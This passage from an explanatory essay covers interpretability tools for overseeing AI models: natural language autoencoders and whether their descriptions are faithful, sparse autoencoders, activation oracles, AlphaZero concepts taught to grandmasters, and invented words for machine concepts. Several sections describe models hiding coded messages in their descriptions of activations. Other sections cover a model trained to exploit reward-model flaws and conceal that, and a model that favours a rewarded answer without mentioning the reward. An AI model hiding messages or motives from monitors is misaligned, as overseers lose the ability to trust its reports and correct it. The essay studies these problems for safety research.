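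The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, though one might expect it to fall because false claims shouldn't help rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that losing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than losing a false one, and that losing an on-topic false claim hurt more than losing an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on a single claim.

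When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as the reconstruction improved, even though the descriptions also became better at distinguishing similar texts. Zhang and Turner found that the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

One reason may be that training penalises the verbaliser little for useless text. *NLA explanations can be shortened* describes training with a small penalty for length. The descriptions became 28% shorter with almost no change in the variance explained, though some of the reduction came from terser wording. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, and confirming findings by other methods.

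### Testing for hidden codes

This design resembles the prizewinning proposals that rewarded a reporter for helping a second model restore the predictor's state, so its descriptions could also carry hidden messages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such messages by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French before reconstruction. The variance explained was only slightly lower than with the original descriptions, and the gap didn't widen during training. Summarising the descriptions lowered the variance explained much more, but a summary also removes ordinary information.

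These tests can detect a code that depends on the choice or order of words, but not one that depends on false content. A French translation keeps the same falsehoods, so arbitrary answers about the Moon could still convey the vault's wiring bit.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), codes like this appeared in all five standard training runs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. Dingeto detected them by looking for false claims that the reconstruction depended on, then switching to a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbaliser. With the new reconstructor, the share of claims that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23% in the parts of the description that carried codes, while true claims kept their effect.

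Evidence from real language models is mixed. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) swapped the reconstructors of two released systems, one for Qwen2.5-7B and one for Gemma-3-12B. On the Qwen descriptions, the Gemma reconstructor did at least as well as Qwen's own. On the Gemma descriptions, the original reconstructor did better on some tests, which suggests that the Gemma describer and reconstructor had developed some conventions of their own.

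### What a good reconstruction proves

*Trying to use NLAs to find out how Qwen 2.5 7B does* puts a tempting inference plainly: the description must be faithful because one can translate it back into the activation. Denamganaï gives a short proof that this doesn't follow. Let σ be any one-to-one relabelling of texts, such as swapping "inside" and "not inside" wherever they occur. Change the verbaliser so that it writes σ(z) instead of z, and change the reconstructor so that it undoes the swap before reading. The new round trip gives

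AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z),

so the score is exactly the same, but every statement about whether the diamond is inside has become its opposite. Reconstruction alone therefore can't guarantee that the words have their ordinary meanings, however high the score.

The proof doesn't show that training would produce such a swap, and the warm start makes one unlikely. But Zhang and Turner found that the warm start matters a lot. For that stage, they asked Claude to write false statements about each passage instead of its best guesses, then trained as usual. The resulting system explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for an ordinary one. Only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6%. They tested just one fairly small model, with less training data than Anthropic used, and even the ordinary version did badly.

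A few true details may account for most of the reconstruction. Claude's false statements usually still quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and a system warm-started on only the paragraph about that word explained 0.67 of the variance. Training does discard text that is the same for every activation. When Zhang and Turner added "Carthage must be destroyed" to every description in the warm start, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps.

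Dingeto tested individual claims by replacing each one with a false alternative and reconstructing the activation again. In a released system for Qwen2.5-7B, the reconstruction depended detectably on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true figure is probably higher, because the method often misses information the activation is known to contain. The reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to rely on the gist.

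In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the training objective rewards identifying an activation, which is different from describing it. Similarly, a librarian can use a shelf mark to fetch exactly the right book, but a reader may learn little about the plot from it.

The loss can also fail to reward true and informative statements. Lek and colleagues imagine an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but the best guess under squared error is the average of those that remain. The average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the description does not reduce the error. Their alternative gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text, and rewards the verbaliser when the text helps to remove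 the noise. This kept most of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

The 20 to 40% of the variance that the round trip loses could be unimportant, or it could include the one thing an overseer needs, and the score doesn't show which. As with CKA, a feature that varies little hardly affects the score. If the vault's diamond bit took the values 0 and 0.1 instead of 0 and 1, a text that gave only the other two bits would still explain 99.5% of the variance. *NLA explanations can be shortened* raises the same concern about real models. Repeating the last word of the input helps the reconstruction a lot but tells an overseer nothing new, while a model's suspicion that someone is testing it might occupy only a small part of the activation.

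### Writing an edited description back into a model

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, people can edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a rhyming couplet. The first line ends with "grab it", and Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, the description already mentions a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then proceeded as follows:

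1. Reconstruct one activation from the original description and another from the edited one.
2. Subtract the first from the second.
3. Scale the difference to a chosen strength and add it to the model's real activation at the line break.

When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

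Like the put function of a lens, this method edits an existing state, so anything the description omits stays in place. Errors common to both reconstructions also cancel out. A stricter test of the writing map is to replace the real activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but in Claude Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse" when the system had trained on the layer where earlier research had located the planning. So an activation rebuilt from a description can sometimes replace the original, but only at a suitable layer, and success with one rhyme doesn't show that the rest of the state survived.

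In a second experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the activation. This made odd numbers much more common than adding a random vector did. They take this as evidence that the description had captured a belief that influenced the choice, though they warn that the model's behaviour in this setting is brittle.

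Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the added vector might act like a new instruction stating that even numbers lose points. The experiment would then show that the state affects the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a particular answer. Someone who wants to know what the model believes needs to distinguish between these, though someone who only wants to change its behaviour can largely ignore the difference.

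### Dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder also makes a round trip, but its code is a list of numbers. The encoder gives each of many thousands of features a strength fᵢ, which is zero for nearly all of them on any given input. Each feature has a fixed direction vᵢ, and the decoder adds the directions up in proportion to their strengths, giving ĥ = b + Σ fᵢvᵢ, where b is a constant vector. In the standard version, training minimises

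‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

where the second term discourages the network from using many features at once and λ sets how strongly.

This round trip involves no human concepts. It goes through a list of numbers, which people are unlikely to mistake for an explanation. A person or a language model labels each feature afterwards, usually by reading the passages where it is most active, so good reconstruction is no evidence that the labels are accurate.

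The part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct can matter a lot. EleutherAI, a research group, cites a 2024 result in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature sparse autoencoder. The model's predictions became about as bad as those of a model trained with 90% less computation.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder. New sparse autoencoders trained on the remainder reconstructed their target less well and found less interpretable features than those trained on the predictable part. This suggests that the predictable part contains more of the features the first dictionary missed. But features that are harder to interpret aren't necessarily less important to the model.

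EleutherAI then tested whether labels could replace the encoder. A language model read a passage and a feature's label, then predicted whether the feature was active on the last token. The dictionary had about 131,000 features, with around 50 active at a time.

- The model found fewer than half of the active features, though it did better on the strongly active ones.
- It correctly ruled out about 90% of the inactive features, which still left some 13,000 false alarms. Even at 99.9% there would be about 130, more than twice the number of features that were really active.
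- When it had to predict how strongly a feature was active, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the true strengths.

Replacing the encoder entirely in this way almost completely destroyed the studied model's performance. Newer models might write better labels, but the test has an advantage over the one used for natural language autoencoders. The model that read the labels had never trained with whatever wrote them, so it could use only the words' ordinary meanings. A verbaliser and reconstructor adapt to each other, which improves their score but makes it a worse measure of what the text ordinarily means.

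### Answers with no return path

Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, so they are similar to the reporter in the vault. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained them on about a million examples with known answers. The oracles had to answer questions about a system prompt they weren't shown, give yes-or-no classifications, or predict the tokens before or after the activation.

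They then tested the oracles on 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the models' internals. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used a natural language autoencoder to describe how such a model's activations differed from those of the original model. They recovered the secret word this way for most of their models.

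An oracle has no reconstructor, so nobody can turn its answer back into an activation to see what was lost. The evidence for its accuracy comes from questions whose answers people already know, but oversight is hardest when people don't know the answer. The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their own oracles why a model had given a reply about electronic locks, the oracle's answer was a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. Rewording a question could change scores by 10%.

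*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) points out that the answers also come without any measure of confidence. The best of the five ways of estimating confidence that it compares is to list the possible answers in advance and have the oracle score each one, which an overseer can't do without knowing the possible answers. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can also have blind spots for particular concepts.

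Open-ended descriptions don't require anyone to think of the right question. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. References to the user really being a Russian speaker kept appearing in the descriptions, long before the model wrote any Russian. This led researchers to find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

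### What readers can learn from the descriptions

The strongest evidence that the descriptions are useful comes from audits. Anthropic trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the models that score its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents then tried to work out the hidden motive without seeing the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that agents with access to the descriptions succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, while those without them succeeded less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. A tool that makes many false claims can still help an auditor, because a correct hint is valuable and the auditor can investigate it further.

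Descriptions can also convey information that a model encodes but doesn't report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to identify an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group and a book's period. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the original text.

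Telling a true account from a similar false one is much harder. For each of about 95 conversations per model, Denamganaï had a language model write a true account and then make false versions by changing one or two claims. A second language model ranked the accounts, scored on a scale where 0% is its performance with mismatched evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking. It scored 12% with the descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% with those for Gemma-3-12B. It scored 92 to 100% with the transcript, and 19% with an activation oracle's answer in place of the description.

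An overseer can learn what a conversation was about from its transcript, so Denamganaï also tested whether the descriptions revealed something the transcript doesn't settle, namely whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear probe could read this from the activation, but the English descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little about its effect.

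More training doesn't necessarily fix such losses. Bazzani and Mossing found that every ability they measured improved during the first 100 training steps, but the descriptions then became worse at revealing a book's period and the techniques behind the model's answers to mathematics problems, even as reconstruction kept improving. Developers who choose the version with the best reconstruction score may pass over an earlier one from which an overseer would learn more. A short final phase that rewarded true claims made the descriptions more accurate, but using this reward throughout training made them vague.

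## What can be done when a model's concept has no human counterpart?

People can sometimes learn a concept they can't translate. In one small study, world-class chess players improved after studying examples of concepts extracted from a chess program. If nobody has learned the concept yet, a reporter can still answer in human terms and warn that the answer leaves out a distinction. But one proposed rule for giving this warning would attach it to almost every "yes" if taken literally.

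### Learning a language without translating it

When one scientific theory replaces another, words such as "mass" and "element" often change meaning. Kuhn (1983), in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, recalls that he and Paul Feyerabend had both claimed that nobody can then define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other. For example, many eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston, and they called oxygen "dephlogisticated air". Modern chemists can work out which gas that name referred to, but they have no term with the same meaning because they don't believe in phlogiston.

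Hilary Putnam objected that it is incoherent to call Galileo's notions incommensurable with ours and then describe them at length. Kuhn replied that people can learn a new language without being able to translate it into their own. Sankey (1991), in *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding*, defends this reply. Translation relates two languages, but a speaker can understand one language without relating it to another. Children learn their first language with nothing to translate it into, and bilingual people don't need to translate either of their languages to understand it.

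Donald Davidson's 1974 objection was more general. To treat an activity as a language, an interpreter has to work out what its speakers mean and believe, and Davidson thought that this already amounts to translating it. So nobody could have evidence of a wholly untranslatable conceptual scheme. If only part of a language resists translation, the interpreter has no clear way to tell whether the speakers have different concepts or just different beliefs.

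Sankey answers the charge of paradox by pointing out that rival theories use small specialised vocabularies within a shared language. Someone can use ordinary English to explain why a term in one theory has no equivalent in the other. This answer works less well for a chess network, which shares no language with people. But researchers can find out that a feature of a network matters by changing it and watching the output, even if they have no idea what the feature means. Davidson's first point is therefore weaker for networks than for speakers. His second point still applies. If a network and a person sort cases differently, the sorting alone doesn't show whether they disagree about the facts or have different concepts.

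English may need new words to express some of what a model represents. Sankey accepts that people can say anything they can think if they may add new words, but considers this trivial. A new word helps only those who have learned it. The theory of condensation also allows for such additions, since its latent variables can contain information that the original variables don't. According to *Condensation*, this represents the idea that people need not be able to define new concepts in terms of old ones.

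A reading map can return more human descriptions as the overseer learns new concepts. In the three-bit vault, an overseer whose only concept is "the diamond is inside" is missing 2 bits of the state. If the overseer learns from examples to recognise the pattern in the wiring, the description can include that pattern, and only 1 bit is missing.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched its network for concepts that don't show up in human play, then tested whether top players could learn them. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction v in the network's activations, and looked for such directions as follows:

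1. Choose a position where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, prefer different moves. The stronger version may have learned something the weaker one lacks.
2. Take the continuation that AlphaZero's search prefers, along with some worse ones that it considered.
3. Find a v for which v·z⁺ is higher than v·z⁻ at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the better and worse continuations. If the point of the plan is to avoid something, reverse the inequality.
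4. Among the suitable directions, choose the one whose entries have the smallest total size. This tends to make most of them zero.

The search produced many directions that were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. One tested whether a concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of positions involving the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if this training improved the earlier version more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

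To test for novelty, the study tried to reconstruct each direction from the activations produced by AlphaZero's games, and then from those produced by human games. It kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This test removed another 27.1%, and fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters. The study therefore shows at most that some of AlphaZero's concepts are teachable, and an overseer can't choose to deal only with those.

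The novelty test is also indirect. Both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, so the test measures whether the concept appears in human games, and a player may understand an idea without getting to use it. Some of the concepts seem to be new combinations of familiar ideas. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, then retreated it to the same square. Three moves later, that weakness makes a queen sacrifice work. Players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the grandmaster who studied this concept called one of its plans "not natural".

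The four participants were all current or former world champions. They began by solving four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words or told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

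| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula can't give one much below 0.3 when eight increases and two decreases add up to a gain of 11 puzzles. That puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported figure, which is still encouraging but far less conclusive.

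Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and mention another possible explanation, that the players may simply have started looking for stranger moves after seeing AlphaZero's answers. A group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped rule this out, as the random positions did for the AI student. The players also had an answer key from AlphaZero, which plays much better than they do. Overseers could use a model's answers as a key only if they already trusted its judgement about the matter in question.

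Chess networks may contain many more concepts that people lack. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50 to 65% from its deeper ones. This suggests that the deeper layers organise the game differently, but it doesn't show that they contain useful new concepts.

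### New words for a model's concepts

The grandmasters learned without anyone naming the concepts, but people who want to discuss a concept need a word for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should invent words both for human concepts they want to teach machines and for machine concepts they need to learn. They concede that a long description in existing words may always be possible. But without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form new words such as "houseboat".

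A new word could also make researchers more careful. If they find a unit that responds to positive reviews and call it the "sentiment neuron", they will tend to assume it tracks what people mean by sentiment. A label such as "sentimentₘ", with m for machine, is a reminder that the model's concept may differ from the human one.

Hewitt and colleagues add a word to a language model by giving the model a new token and training only the vector for that token. Each training example consists of a prompt containing the word, a preferred response, and a rejected response. Because the rest of the model stays frozen, it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

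They tried this with three words on Google's Gemma models:

- **Length.** The ordinary model never obeyed requests for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. With a new word in place of "ensure", it did so much more often.
- **Diversity.** The model had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It chose 5 or 7 so often that even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of finding the right one, while ten random guesses would give 69%. A new word for variety greatly improved its chances.
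- **The model's own "good".** Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the new word's vector learned to favour the highest-scoring over the lowest-scoring. Asking for "extremely good" answers, with the new word for "good", gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5. Asking for "extremely not good" ones gave 3.2.

The words for length and diversity teach the model human concepts. Only the third word conveys one of the model's concepts to people, and they learned little from it beyond that Gemma gives refusals low scores. When asked for an extremely "not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma declined on safety grounds. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it.

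Researchers can ask a model what a new word means to it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), a small Gemma model learned new words for seven kinds of answer, such as flattering, wrong or single-sentence ones. The researchers asked it to describe each word, had a stronger model summarise its replies, and put the summary into a prompt in place of the word. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples, and the summaries closed 83%.

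A description can pass this test without being accurate. The description of the word for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, but it was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters. Such replies are wrong, but the description would give a reader a poor idea of the training examples. For a word that made the model use "like" more often, the description closed only 32% of the gap, while the word itself closed 103%.

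Some single-word synonyms were stranger. When asked for synonyms of its word for single-sentence answers, the model suggested "lack", among other words. Asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. An overseer who read "lack" in a model's report and took it in its ordinary sense would misunderstand the report.

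In another experiment, they trained a new word to mean answers that have a higher probability under a Gemini model than a reference answer does. People can't judge this by reading the answers. The small model met the requirement 67% of the time when the prompt used the new word, and 28% when it contained five examples instead. A new word can therefore let people ask for a property they still can't recognise.

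### Old words with new meanings

A reporter could also avoid new words by giving existing words more precise meanings. The Alignment Forum post that distinguished latent beliefs from latent information warns against doing this without telling anyone. In its example, the overseers use "water" for both water and moonshine, and a robber swaps their bottle of moonshine for real water.

If a reporter has silently restricted "water" to H₂O, it answers "yes" after the swap when the overseers ask whether the vault holds a bottle of water, which hides the loss. If nobody had touched the bottle, the reporter would have answered "no", and the overseers would have thought that someone had stolen it. Because the wording is the same as before, the overseers have no sign that they should interpret the answers differently. A separate word for each liquid would at least show them that they had something to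 learn.

The post's preferred solution is to teach people the missing distinction and then answer the question. If that isn't possible, it suggests answering in existing human terms and adding a warning that the answer "glosses over details beyond your ken". The reporter would decide when to warn people as follows:

1. List the possible answers and the ways in which people might refine their concepts.
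2. Work out whether each answer would be true under each refinement, perhaps giving more weight to refinements that people are more likely to adopt.
3. If the truth of any answer varies a lot between refinements, give the best answer in existing human terms, with a warning.
4. Otherwise, average the results for each answer and give the one with the highest average, without a warning.

Suppose we score a true answer as 1 and a false one as 0. If refinements with a total weight of p make an answer true, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 1/4, when p is one half. Here is how three refinements of "water" affect the truth of "there is a bottle of water in the vault":

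| Meaning of "water" | Nobody touches the moonshine | The robber leaves real water |
|---|---|---|
| H₂O only | False | True |
| Moonshine only | True | False |
| Either liquid | True | True |

With equal weights, p is 2/3 in both columns and the variance is about 0.22, so the overseers get the same answer and the same warning whether or not there was a robbery. A more useful question is whether anything relevant to the original question has changed since yesterday. If nobody touches the bottle, the answer is "no" under every refinement, so the reporter gives no warning. After the swap, the answer is "yes" under two refinements and "no" under the third, so the reporter warns the overseers.

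### Which refinements count?

The larger difficulty is deciding which refinements to include. In the three-bit vault, four states count as "the diamond is inside". Suppose a refinement may narrow this concept to any selection of those states, even none. There are 2⁴ = 16 selections, and each state belongs to eight of them. If the diamond is inside, half the refinements make "inside" true and half make it false, which gives the highest possible variance. Every correct "yes" would therefore come with a warning, but a correct "no" never would, because narrowing a concept can't make it apply to more states.

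Asking about changes doesn't solve this, because something in the vault is always changing, even if only the dust, and some refinement will depend on it. The reporter must therefore consider only relevant refinements. The post describes relevance as a tricky question and, to keep the proposal simple, treats everything in the predictor's model as relevant.

Giving more weight to the refinements people are likely to adopt reduces the number of warnings, but may remove the wrong ones. Suppose that people who learned about the two liquids would have a 98% chance of reserving "water" for H₂O and a 1% chance of adopting each alternative in the table. After the robbery, the refinements that make "there is a bottle of water in the vault" true have a total weight of 0.99. The variance is about 0.01, so the reporter answers "yes" without a warning. How people would redefine a word is a poor guide to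 which liquid they need. To avoid this mistake, a weighting would have to account for what people value, or would come to value if they understood the difference.

The post suggests training the reporter on experts who pretend to answer questions for people with coarser concepts, such as people in 1763. Modern experts know both sets of concepts, so they can check whether a warning was appropriate. But all the training examples would involve distinctions that people have already made, so good performance would be weak evidence that the reporter could recognise an important distinction that nobody has made yet.

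### What to do after a warning

Even if the reporter warns overseers about every important distinction, its warnings could be hard to use if most are false alarms. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 plans depend on a distinction that matters, and the reporter flags all 10. If it also flags 30% of the other 990 plans, the overseers receive 307 warnings, and only about 3% of them matter. The overseers would probably start to ignore the warnings.

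More capable models would make the problem worse, because more of their plans would depend on things people don't understand. According to the post, overseers who approve such plans anyway have given up oversight, while those who reject them all may get little more from the AI than they could from human experts.

Overseers can also ask for a plan that achieves the same goal but doesn't trigger a warning, try the plan on a small scale, or keep some of the original material in case the distinction turns out to matter. They don't need to understand the distinction first, because the predictor could compare the plans' results using its own concepts.

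Overseers can also use the warnings to decide what to learn. If many warnings involve the same feature of the model, researchers could collect pairs of situations that differ in that feature and show them to people, much as Schut and colleagues taught grandmasters with puzzles. Once people can tell the situations apart, they can name the distinction and decide whether they care about it. To learn the distinction, they must be able to observe the difference, or at least its effects. For moonshine and water, holding a flame to a spoonful of each would probably be enough.
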